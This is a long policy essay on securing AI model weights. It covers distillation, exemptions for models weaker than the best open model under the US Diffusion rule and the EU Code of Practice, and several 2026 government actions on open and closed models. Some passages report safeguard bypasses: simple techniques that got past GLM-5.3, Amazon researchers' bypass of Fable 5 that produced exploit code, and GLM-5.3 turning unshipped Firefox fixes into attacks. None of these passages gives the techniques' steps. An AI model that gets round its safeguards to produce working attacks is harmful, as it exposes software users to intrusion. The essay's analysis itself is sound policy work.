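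Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best evidence of how much a few months can matter in hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and could also build complete attacks without human help. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product, but AISI had also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of earlier Chinese open models.

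Those five months would have been much less useful if criminals had stolen Mythos Preview in April. But the number of flaws found doesn't measure the harm prevented, because defenders still had to fix the flaws and get people to install the fixes, and attackers might never have found many of them.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) doubts that a leak in April would have been a disaster. He had argued a few weeks earlier that it would have caused more cyberattacks by accelerating an existing trend. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October made him less comfortable. He largely stood by his view, but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming.

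What happened after GLM-5.3's release is weaker evidence about an April leak than Lambert's argument requires. By the time Z.ai published the weights, defenders had been working with Mythos Preview for months. The calm that followed might mean that such models are less dangerous than people feared, or that the head start worked. These explanations have opposite implications for security, and a month of public reports isn't enough to tell which is right.

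Some attacks exploit the time between a security fix being published and reaching users, which is much shorter than any lag between closed and open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to lure people to a malicious web page. Because a freely available model can already produce these attacks, securing closed weights does nothing to prevent them, but faster updates would.

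### Distillation

A competitor can also shorten the lag by distilling a closed model. The weights stay on their server throughout, so even SL5 protection for them would not prevent this.

Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling Claude through about 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges. Alibaba denies it. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass as busy customers. The figures alone do not show who controlled the accounts, whether anyone trained a model on the answers, or how much such a model improved. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 29 billion, whereas developers train large models on trillions. Distillation on that scale would more plausibly improve a model's use of its existing knowledge than supply most of its knowledge.

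In July 2026, Anthropic argued that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies partly escape the limits of American chip controls. Amodei thought distillation could bring China within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. That is plausible, because a company can't copy a model's answers until it can use the model, and training on them then takes time. A developer that restricts access to its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, also delays the copying.

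Measures against distillation therefore make weight security more valuable. If they lengthened the lag from 3 months to 6, the value of protecting each model would double under the formula. Without them, weight security protects less, because a competitor can get much of the benefit of stealing the weights by paying for accounts and distilling the model.

It is unclear how much distillation shortens the present lag. Interconnects attributes Kimi K3 to competent work across data, algorithms, architecture and tools. In Moonshot's own experiments, a new way of passing information between a model's layers matched the standard design with 20% less training compute. Moonshot would keep these strengths even if distillation ended completely.

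### Leaked research methods

A thief could also steal research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief who stole about eight months' worth of these improvements could train an equally good model with half the computing power. Stolen methods can also shorten the lag for every later model, whereas the advantage from stolen weights ends when an open model catches up.

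Methods are also harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. A useful idea may be short enough to explain in conversation, so limiting how fast data can leave a building does little to protect it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain methods. The experts they consulted thought approaches through people, including careless conversations and conference talks, were highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

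Their framework has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. A company must first protect the model's weights and then add further measures, mainly compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people know a complete method. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal document classification and programmes to detect disloyal staff. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company might need shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. It probably could not arrange some of these without government help.

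A company can secure its weights and its methods to different levels, for instance SL4 and ISL2. That would protect it better against criminals than against a rival state, which could recruit someone who knows how the company made the weights instead of stealing them.

Protecting methods conflicts with openness more directly than protecting weights does. A developer can guard its weights until release day and then publish them as planned. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, and outsiders need to know a model's architecture to run it. A developer can publish the weights and withhold its training recipe, but if the valuable idea is in the architecture, the release reveals it too. The stricter insight levels would also restrict the papers and conversations through which open developers learn from one another.

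## Exemptions for models weaker than the best open model

Once anyone can download a better model, a thief gains little by stealing a closed one, so a law could stop requiring developers to protect it. A relative exemption does this by lifting a requirement for any model weaker than the best open-weights model, so the threshold rises whenever someone publishes a stronger one. The two main legal examples are a US export rule from January 2025, which the government abandoned four months later, and the security commitment in the EU's Code of Practice.

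### How the Diffusion rule controlled weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. Most of it concerned AI chips, but it also created a control, numbered 4E091, on the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Companies generally needed a licence to send these weights abroad. The bureau would normally approve licences for 18 close partners, including Japan and Germany, and refuse them for all other destinations. An exception let companies based in the United States or those 18 places store weights in most countries without a licence if the storage site was secure enough.

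The conditions for using the exception amounted to a weight security requirement. They appear in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule. The company had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave those machines through each connection. If a connection was fast enough to copy out the weights within six months, the company could use it only for a narrow service, such as answering users' questions. For a one-terabyte model, this restriction applies to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second, a sixteenth of the illustrative limit used earlier.

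The conditions end with an exemption for the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A developer could therefore have published a controlled model worldwide without a licence, even though the bureau would probably have refused a licence to send the same file to a single Brazilian laboratory.

### What "published" means, and why the government spared open weights

American export law already excluded published technology before the Diffusion rule. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, technology counts as published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section lists posting on a public website as one way to do this. Because the test is whether people may pass copies on, a licence that only forbids military use would probably not stop a model from counting as published,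 but one that forbids users to share the weights might.

The same section makes an exception for computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun frame. They stay under export controls even after someone posts them online. The government could have written a similar exception for dangerous model weights, but it decided not to.

In explaining its decision, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because developers of closed models had better methods that they kept secret. It also thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". Small research groups could use them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had built many of the leading translation applications on them. The bureau promised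 to keep watching for heightened risks.

This is a government's version of the argument that the benefits of release outweigh the harms. It depends partly on open models being less capable than the best closed ones, so it would not automatically justify publishing a model that was better than every closed one.

### How the moving limit worked

The rule's introduction describes an exemption for closed models "less powerful" than the most powerful open one. The legal text of 4E091 sets a different test, in three steps:

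1. Find the most capable published model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.
2. Work out how many training operations the most efficient published methods would need to produce an equally capable model. Call this number L.
3. Exempt any closed model whose own training used fewer than L operations.

Ability therefore determines the reference model, but training compute determines which closed models are exempt. L was meant not to fall when training methods improved, so that exporters could rely on it. A company could classify its own model, using guidance from the bureau or technical opinions from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask the bureau to decide.

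The bureau wanted to reduce the cost to closed developers, and reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. In January 2025 the exemption probably exempted no models. If no open model had used more than 10^26 operations, L was presumably below 10^26 too, and the rule already excluded closed models that small. The exemption would have had an effect only once open models became larger.

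A separate provision covered closed models built on published ones, because users need to fine-tune open models for their own purposes. Such a model stayed exempt as long as the additional training did not exceed

max(2.5 × 10^25, 0.25 × L) operations.

The bureau's introduction gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, but exporters had to follow the control text, which gives 2.5 × 10^25. The control text's figure also fits the rest of the rule, since it is 25% of 10^26. In *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff reads the 25% as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, but the control text applies it to L, the number needed with efficient methods. If a developer used 4 × 10^26 operations to train an open model that efficient methods could match with 2 × 10^26, the law firm's reading would allow 10^26 further operations, while the control text would allow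 only 5 × 10^25.

This allowance went further than the exemption for weaker models, because a company could privately improve the best open model until it was better than any public model and still export the result without a licence. The bureau called the permitted amount relatively small, but even the fixed part is two and a half times the 10^25 operations at which EU law presumes a model carries systemic risk. The best defence of the allowance is that a thief who wanted the improved model could start from the same public weights and do the extra training himself, though a criminal gang could hardly afford that much training.

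### The withdrawal of the rule

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security objected to the burden on companies and to treating dozens of countries as second-tier partners. The announcement did not mention open models or either exemption.

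The formal repeal took longer. The law firm Pillsbury reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in November 2025 whether the press release counted as a rule. It also reported that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the bureau sent the White House a final rule meant to rescind parts of the Diffusion rule in February 2026, then withdrew it in March.

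The government withdrew the rule for reasons unrelated to the exemption, so the withdrawal is not evidence against the exemption's design. There is also no evidence that the design works, because officials never had to apply it to a real dispute over two models.

### The European version

The EU's exemption is much shorter. Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The exemption does not mention training compute or specify a test for inferiority or who decides. In practice, the developer therefore makes the comparison first, and the EU's AI Office may disagree later.

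CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the AI Act. A signatory with an exempt model can therefore argue that it owes no further security for the model's weights. A company that has not signed must show that its protection is "adequate" under the Act. It could reasonably argue that a model weaker than one anyone can download for free needs little protection, but no text settles the matter in its favour.

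An exempt signatory still has to assess its model's risks and report serious incidents, because the exemption lifts only Commitment 6.

### Four models under both rules

A hypothetical example shows how the two exemptions differ. Three companies have closed models called Summit, Thrift and Bulk. A fourth company publishes Commons and later a stronger model, Commons 2. All three closed models are large enough that both rules would cover them without an exemption. The open developer uses the most efficient published methods, so L equals the number of operations it used to train its best model. The scores are out of 100.

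| Model | Weights | Training operations | General score | Biology score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | Closed | 8 × 10^26 | 90 | 90 |
| Thrift | Closed | 1.6 × 10^26 | 78 | 65 |
| Bulk | Closed | 4 × 10^26 | 66 | 80 |
| Commons | Open | 2 × 10^26 | 70 | 60 |
| Commons 2, released later | Open | 5 × 10^26 | 82 | 70 |

The European result depends on whether "inferior" means worse overall or worse in every relevant subject, so the next table shows the result under both readings.

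| Closed model | Diffusion rule | Code, judged by general score | Code, judged subject by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, before Commons 2 | Controlled | Covered | Covered |
| Thrift, before Commons 2 | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Bulk, before Commons 2 | Controlled | Exempt | Covered |
| Summit, after Commons 2 | Controlled | Covered | Covered |
| Thrift, after Commons 2 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
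| Bulk, after Commons 2 | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

While Commons is the best open model, the American rule exempts Thrift, but the Code does not. Thrift's developer used secret methods to get more ability from less computation, so the American rule exempts the model even though it is better than anything a thief could download. Bulk's developer used a great deal of computing power to make a mediocre model. The American rule controls Bulk, while the Code exempts it if the Code goes by general scores.

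Commons 2 removes both disagreements unless models are compared subject by subject. In that case, the security requirements still apply to Bulk, which is worse than Commons 2 in general but better at biology.

Whether the American Diffusion rule would have controlled Thrift also depends on where its training data came from. If more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the rule added the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model was closed, the rule also added the operations used to train it. If Thrift's developer had distilled it from Summit, Thrift's total would have been at least 9.6 × 10^26 operations, and the rule would have controlled it both before and after Commons 2. If the developer had distilled it from Commons, the rule would have added only the operations used to generate the data. This distinction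 is sensible because anyone can use Commons in the same way.

### Ranking models by compute or by ability

Compute has practical advantages as the criterion for an exemption. Developers set a compute budget before they start training, as the bureau pointed out, so a company can know in advance whether its model will need a licence. Test scores come later and depend on how hard the tester tries to get good answers, so a developer that wants an exemption has a reason to make less effort.

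But compute is a poor guide to capability when one company has better methods than everyone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported that better methods used to halve the computing power needed for a given level of capability about every eight months. A closed developer whose secret methods are eight months ahead can therefore match Commons with half the operations. If it trained a model with slightly fewer than 2 × 10^26 operations, the Diffusion rule would still have exempted that model, even though it would be about as good as one that needed almost 4 × 10^26 with published methods.

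The bureau fixed L to give exporters certainty, but that makes this worse over time. At the same rate of progress, sixteen months after officials set L at 2 × 10^26 operations, a company could use that many to train a model that would have needed 8 × 10^26 when L was set. The exemption would then cover models far better than the open one that justified it, even if no one had published anything since.

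Comparing abilities directly, as the Code does, fits the purpose better because a thief cares about what a model can do. But the result depends on the choice of tests, because open models look closer to closed ones on public benchmarks than on private ones. If officials relied on public benchmarks, an open model could appear to overtake closed models that were still some months ahead of it, and the closed models' developers could relax their security too early.

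A workable exemption would probably use compute only to decide which models need a comparison, and then have outside testers compare those models with the best open model on private tests. Testing would cost more than checking compute in a training log, but the cost seems justified for the few companies whose models are close to the limit.

### Weaker in general but stronger in biology

The Diffusion rule used an aggregate of benchmarks, so weakness in one subject could hide strength in another. The bureau itself warned that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons. Such a model might write poor essays and fail at programming, and would then score badly on an aggregate of general tests. It might also need far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, in which case the rule would not have covered it even without the exemption.

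Model rankings change with the test. GLM-5.2 was further behind closed models on a long simulated attack than on short hacking tasks. A closed model could therefore match GLM-5.2 on the short tasks and still be the one a criminal would prefer for a whole intrusion.

The Code's wording can be read as comparing models by subject. Commitment 6 is meant to keep particular risks at an acceptable level, so it would make little sense for weakness at arithmetic to exempt a model that is unusually good at biology. The phrase "at least one model" also suggests that a single open model has to be better in every relevant respect. If one open model is better at hacking and another at biology, a closed model could be second in both subjects without either open model being better than it in both.

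If a closed model had to be weaker than the best open model at every ability to qualify, almost none would be exempt, because nearly all of them are better at something. A company should not have to apply strict security to a model just because it writes better Portuguese. The comparison therefore has to be limited to dangerous abilities, and someone has to list them and maintain good tests for each. This is harder than computing one average score, but developers who follow safety frameworks already test for most of these abilities separately.

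Neither exemption depends on how easily people can run the models. A closed model that runs on a laptop would count as weaker than a slightly better open model that needs dozens of AI chips, even though a petty criminal might much prefer the laptop model.

### When one company's release ends another's duties

In the example, Thrift's developer has to follow Commitment 6 only until Commons 2 is released, even though neither Thrift nor the people who want to steal it have changed. The company that released Commons 2 may be in another country and may never have signed the Code, and it does not have to explain itself to the developers whose security duties it ended. Since the best open models in late 2026 came from China, Chinese companies were in effect deciding when European security duties ended.

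Most of this follows from how little a thief would gain by stealing an exempt model, though it looks alarming. A criminal can download Commons 2 wherever its developer is based, so making Thrift's developer spend millions to protect a worse model wouldn't deny the criminal anything. A hostile government would also have little to gain from publishing a strong model to weaken its rivals' security, because the exemption would cover only models worse than the one it had published.

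The case for an exemption fails if the comparison between models is wrong. A developer could tune an open model to do well on well-known tests, whether to trigger the exemption or just for publicity, and so free other companies from protecting models that are actually better. A new open release should therefore not exempt anyone until an independent evaluator has tested it.

A thief could also raise the limit by posting stolen weights online. The definition of "published" has no requirement about who makes the technology available, and under the Code it matters only whether people can download the weights. If someone stole Summit and posted it, the developers of Thrift and Bulk could argue that their duties had ended. That would be harsh on Summit's developer, but the argument would be reasonable, because leaked weights would be as useful to criminals as weights released deliberately.

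Security is also hard to restore once it has been relaxed. If Thrift's developer relaxes its protection and then fine-tunes Thrift until it beats Commons 2, Commitment 6 applies again. By then an intruder may already be inside the company's systems, waiting for the better version. A company that plans to keep improving its models would be wise to keep most of its security in place, so the exemption will save it less money than it first appears to.

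A relative exemption most benefits companies that never expect to lead. A firm that trains a closed model to process insurance claims, for example, may always be behind the best open model. Under a fixed threshold, it could one day have to defend its weights against professional hackers, because computing is getting cheaper and ordinary models will pass 10^26 operations. A relative exemption spares it that expense while it stays behind. Larger companies also benefit, because they can move their older models to cheaper storage or share them with more partners, and concentrate their best security on the newest one.

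The exemption should lift only the duties that keep weights secret, not those that protect against tampering. A hospital that relies on Bulk is harmed if an attacker alters the model's weights, even when better models are available for download. The Diffusion rule's storage conditions required strong protection for both the integrity and the secrecy of weights, but only for models the rule controlled. The Code's exemption lifts Commitment 6's measures against both tampering and theft.

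### The open model that sets the limit

The exemption is based on whether the theft of a closed model would add to the danger already posed by the best open model. It doesn't address whether the open model is itself too dangerous. If Commons 2 could help someone make a biological weapon, that would be a good reason to stop worrying about the theft of Thrift, but Commons 2 itself would still be a serious danger.

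*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that exemptions like these made the Diffusion rule's control on weights largely symbolic. That claim is too strong for closed models. Summit, the model a foreign intelligence service would most want, stays under control throughout the example. The criticism applies better to the idea that such a rule could keep dangerous abilities away from hostile actors in general. It could do so only while the developers of the best models chose not to publish them.

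In practice, the limit can also only rise, because nobody can recall an open model. If Summit's developer published its weights, every closed model in the example would become exempt under both rules. Developers would then have no duty to protect these models from theft, and criminals would already have the best one. This makes sense as a rule about theft, because thieves would have nothing better to steal. The decision to publish Summit is a separate matter, which the Diffusion rule left entirely to the developer. The Code's Commitment 4 covers that decision, but not for a foreign developer that has never signed the Code.

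## Why supporters of open models expect security rules to lead to bans

None of the security duties described so far forbids an open release, and the EU's Code even exempts closed models when a better open model exists. Many supporters of open models still distrust such duties because they expect bans to follow. They argue that once legislators accept that the theft of some weights would be too dangerous, they will decide that publishing those weights is too dangerous as well. They expect officials to then use their power to protect weights to stop people from publishing them.

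A restriction that follows a security rule supports this claim only if the rule made the restriction more likely, for instance by creating a legal power that officials would otherwise have lacked or by making a ban look like a small further step. Supporters of open models can point to a California bill from 2024, an export order from June 2026, and an attempt a month later to keep American companies from using Chinese models.

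### SB 1047 and the duty to shut a model down

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, is the best example of a bill imposing a duty that only someone in control of the weights could meet. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to set up protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, taking account of attackers as capable as foreign intelligence services. The developer would also have had to be able to shut the model down completely.

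A company can fully shut down a closed model but not copies that strangers have downloaded. The bill's early text described a full shutdown as including copies and modified versions, and it did not clearly limit this to the ones the developer controlled. Read strictly, it would have banned the open release of any covered model, though it contained no explicit ban.

Meta, then the leading American publisher of open models, told Wiener that the bill would discourage open releases. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to switch off. By then, legislators had already changed the wording that caused this fear, limiting the shutdown duty to models and modified copies under the developer's control.

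Modified copies were harder to deal with. Early drafts made developers consider what other people could get a model to do by fine-tuning it, however little they spent. In August, legislators amended the bill to make anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, responsible for the result. Below those thresholds, the original developer still had to take reasonable care over what the modified version might do. A start-up that spent $1 million adapting one of Meta's models would therefore not have been responsible for the result, but Meta would still have had to consider what the start-up, or a criminal with a few hundred dollars, might make the model do.

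SB 1047 would also have barred developers from releasing a covered model to the public if doing so created an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. The restriction applied to both open and closed models, but developers of open models would have found it harder to satisfy because users can remove the safeguards.

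Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people would use them, so it might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He did not discuss open models in his veto message. The next year's law, SB 53, has no shutdown requirement, and its security clause covers only unreleased weights.

Wiener proposed the security rule and the restriction on release in the same bill, so the restriction did not grow out of an earlier security rule. California then adopted a security rule without the restriction, the opposite of what supporters of open models expect. But the early draft shows how a badly worded security duty can accidentally become a ban. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, according to an article from Lieu's office, and it could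 bring back this danger. If a shutdown duty covers copies that the developer no longer controls, no open developer can comply with it.

### The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 took effect immediately and without warning. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence.

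Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export without first consulting the public on a new regulation. The licence requirement covered all foreign access to the two models, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut out all of them.

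The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, considered the bypass a grave vulnerability and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow, the flaws were minor and already known, and the government had given it only verbal evidence.

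Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable 5's demonstration was special. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

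The order lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the department let selected partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5. Cybersecurity News (2026) quotes a further letter, dated 30 June, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Customers got access back the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

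The government acted because it worried about what customers could get the model to do. No weight security rule was involved, and the weights stayed on the company's servers throughout. The department relied on an existing rule about foreign military intelligence and a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the abandoned Diffusion rule would have given the department a ready-made category for model weights, but officials acted without one. Supporters of open models who had opposed the Diffusion rule to keep export law away from AI models therefore gained little protection from its withdrawal.

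The order still gave supporters of open models a reason to worry. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison called it reasonable for the signatories of Microsoft's open letter to guard against limits on open models after what had happened to Fable 5. If one narrow way past a closed model's safeguards justifies a worldwide licence requirement, an equally capable open model could never meet that standard, because anyone can remove its safeguards entirely. But the government did not apply the standard consistently. Rozenshtein reports that it had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

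### What the same theory would mean for published weights

Commerce's legal position was weakest on whether using a model counts as receiving an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that remote use of software was not an export if the provider did not transfer the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

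Harvard Law Review considers a possible reply, that giving foreign companies access to a model amounts to handing over the technology because they can extract its abilities by distillation. It compares this with ordinary software, where skilled people can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. The export rules do not treat giving that running version to a foreigner in the United States as an export, and laborious extraction of a model's abilities would seem to deserve the same treatment.

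None of this helps an open developer, who does hand over the technology. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and giving someone access to them is probably an export, according to Harvard Law Review. A court could reject the June order and still uphold a similar one that stopped a developer from sending out its weights.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the weights, any use of the model, and particular dangerous answers. Controls on them would affect an open model differently before and after its release.

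| What counts as the export | Effect on a closed model | Effect before an open release | Effect after an open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff and partners need a licence to handle the file | A public download would need a licence for every foreign recipient | Probably none, because published technology is outside the rules |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign customer needs a licence | Foreign testers need a licence | Probably none, for the same reason |
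| Dangerous answers | Foreign customers who might get such answers need a licence | Foreign testers might need a licence | A company running the model for foreign customers might need a licence |

The last possibility arises because publishing a model's weights does not publish everything the model will write. If an American cloud company ran an open model for a customer abroad and the model wrote an attack program, the government could argue that the company had exported that program. It could hardly argue the same about the model's developer if the customer had run the model on their own machine.

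For the developer, much depends on when a restriction arrives. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, it promised to publish the weights on July 27, about ten days later. Suppose an American company had made the same promise and Commerce had sent it an "is informed" letter before the release date. The company could argue that the export regulations exclude published technology and let people publish without permission. Commerce could answer that the weights were not yet published when the letter arrived. The company seems to have the better argument, but most companies would probably wait, because uploading the file would risk criminal penalties if they turned out to be wrong.

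Commerce could also change the regulations so that some weights stay controlled even after publication, as it has done for files used to make gun frames. That would be a real step towards a ban, though courts might limit it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but thinks any licensing system for them should include free speech protections either way. An article in Just Security argues that export controls would also force open developers to check who their users are, and so destroy the open access that makes these models useful.

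Even after a large model's weights are public, the computing power needed to run it could still serve as a chokepoint of the kind Khawam describes. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the chips in a third country. The rule could make it harder for some foreign companies to run a model as large as Kimi K3, but it does not stop anyone from publishing or downloading one. Commerce had already stretched export law in June to cover remote access to a model, and the November rule extended it to remote access to hardware.

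### The attempt to bar Chinese models

The third episode concerned open models already in circulation. Officials had considered restrictions well before Kimi K3. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying in August 2025 that Washington had been debating a ban on open models a year earlier. He presented the Trump administration as opposed to a ban. But Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that parts of the administration were looking for ways to restrict Chinese models in 2025.

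| Proposal considered in 2025 | How it would have worked |
|---|---|
| Entity List | Put Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist, so that dealing with them would need a licence |
| Official advisory | Warn American companies about Chinese AI developers, to discourage them from using the models |
| Order on hosting | Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches |
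| Supply chain rules | Use the Commerce Department's powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models |

Axios reports that officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all of these efforts. The blacklist would also have been an awkward tool, because it mainly controls what companies send to a listed firm, and someone who downloads a Chinese model from an American website may be sending the developer nothing.

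The release of Kimi K3 revived the idea. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". In late July, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the list. He thought a complete ban would be a mistake, partly because American companies could use Chinese models, as Hugging Face had just done, for security work that closed models refused to do.

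The industry responded quickly with an open letter from Microsoft, which appeared on 24 July with 77 signatories, according to PPC Land. Anthropic did not sign, but replied that it had never advocated a ban. It argued that barring American companies from using Chinese models would do little to stop criminals, who are rarely legitimate American businesses. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reported that the White House had considered sanctions and trade bans but backed off for now after the industry objected.

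Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that as of mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower response that combines technical defences against distillation, bans on government purchases and support for American open models. A procurement ban can matter a great deal to a company that sells to the government, but other companies can still use the models.

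Weight security rules had little to do with any of this. The officials' public complaint was about distillation, which leaves the weights on the developer's servers. Some people also worried about dependence. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares the free models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and argues that China gives away the weights so that other countries will come to depend on the products around them. Both concerns are about Chinese power, and neither requires a view on how well Anthropic or OpenAI should guard their servers.

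A ban on Chinese models would not necessarily become a ban on open models. It might increase demand for American open models, since companies that gave up Kimi or Qwen would need a replacement. An article in Just Security warns that the opposite policy, shutting down open development in the United States, would lead other countries to build on Chinese models.

The proposed order on hosting comes closest to what supporters of open models fear. It would have imposed a security condition without formally banning the models. But no careful company can guarantee that a system will never be breached, so many hosts would presumably have dropped them. A weight security law could have the same effect if it demanded such a guarantee. This is one reason to prefer duties of reasonable care, which a company can meet even if an attacker eventually succeeds.

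The Chinese government might limit the supply of Chinese models before the US government does. Uren cites reports that it was considering export restrictions on new open models, and he expects it to grow uneasy as the models get better at hacking. If it imposed the restrictions, American users would lose access to future Chinese models.

### Who might want a ban

Some supporters of open models think the companies that sell closed ones are behind the pressure for restrictions. One source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies approach the administration with a proposal to ban open models. Sacks wrote that the leading closed developers wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. The motive is plausible, since a good free model makes it harder to charge high prices. But the evidence for the lobbying is one anonymous source, and OpenAI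 and Google both signed the letter against restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. He considers distillation a form of learning that policymakers have wrongly called theft. If he is right that open developers rely on distillation, strict rules against it could leave open models legal but much weaker.

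His criticism applies less well to mandatory testing. The testing rule that Anthropic wants could stop an open release if the testers assumed that users would remove the safeguards, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. But that decision would block one dangerous model and leave most open models unaffected. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, wants mandatory testing instead of a ban, with Chinese models treated the same as any others. An article in Tech Policy Press likewise calls banning open models a terrible idea but says they should not be exempt from rules that reduce risk on that account.

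People who expect security rules to lead to bans can correctly reply that a testing rule gives officials the power they would need for a ban. But that power would come from the testing rule, and a government could spend decades requiring companies to secure their weights without gaining it.

### Whether security rules make a ban more likely

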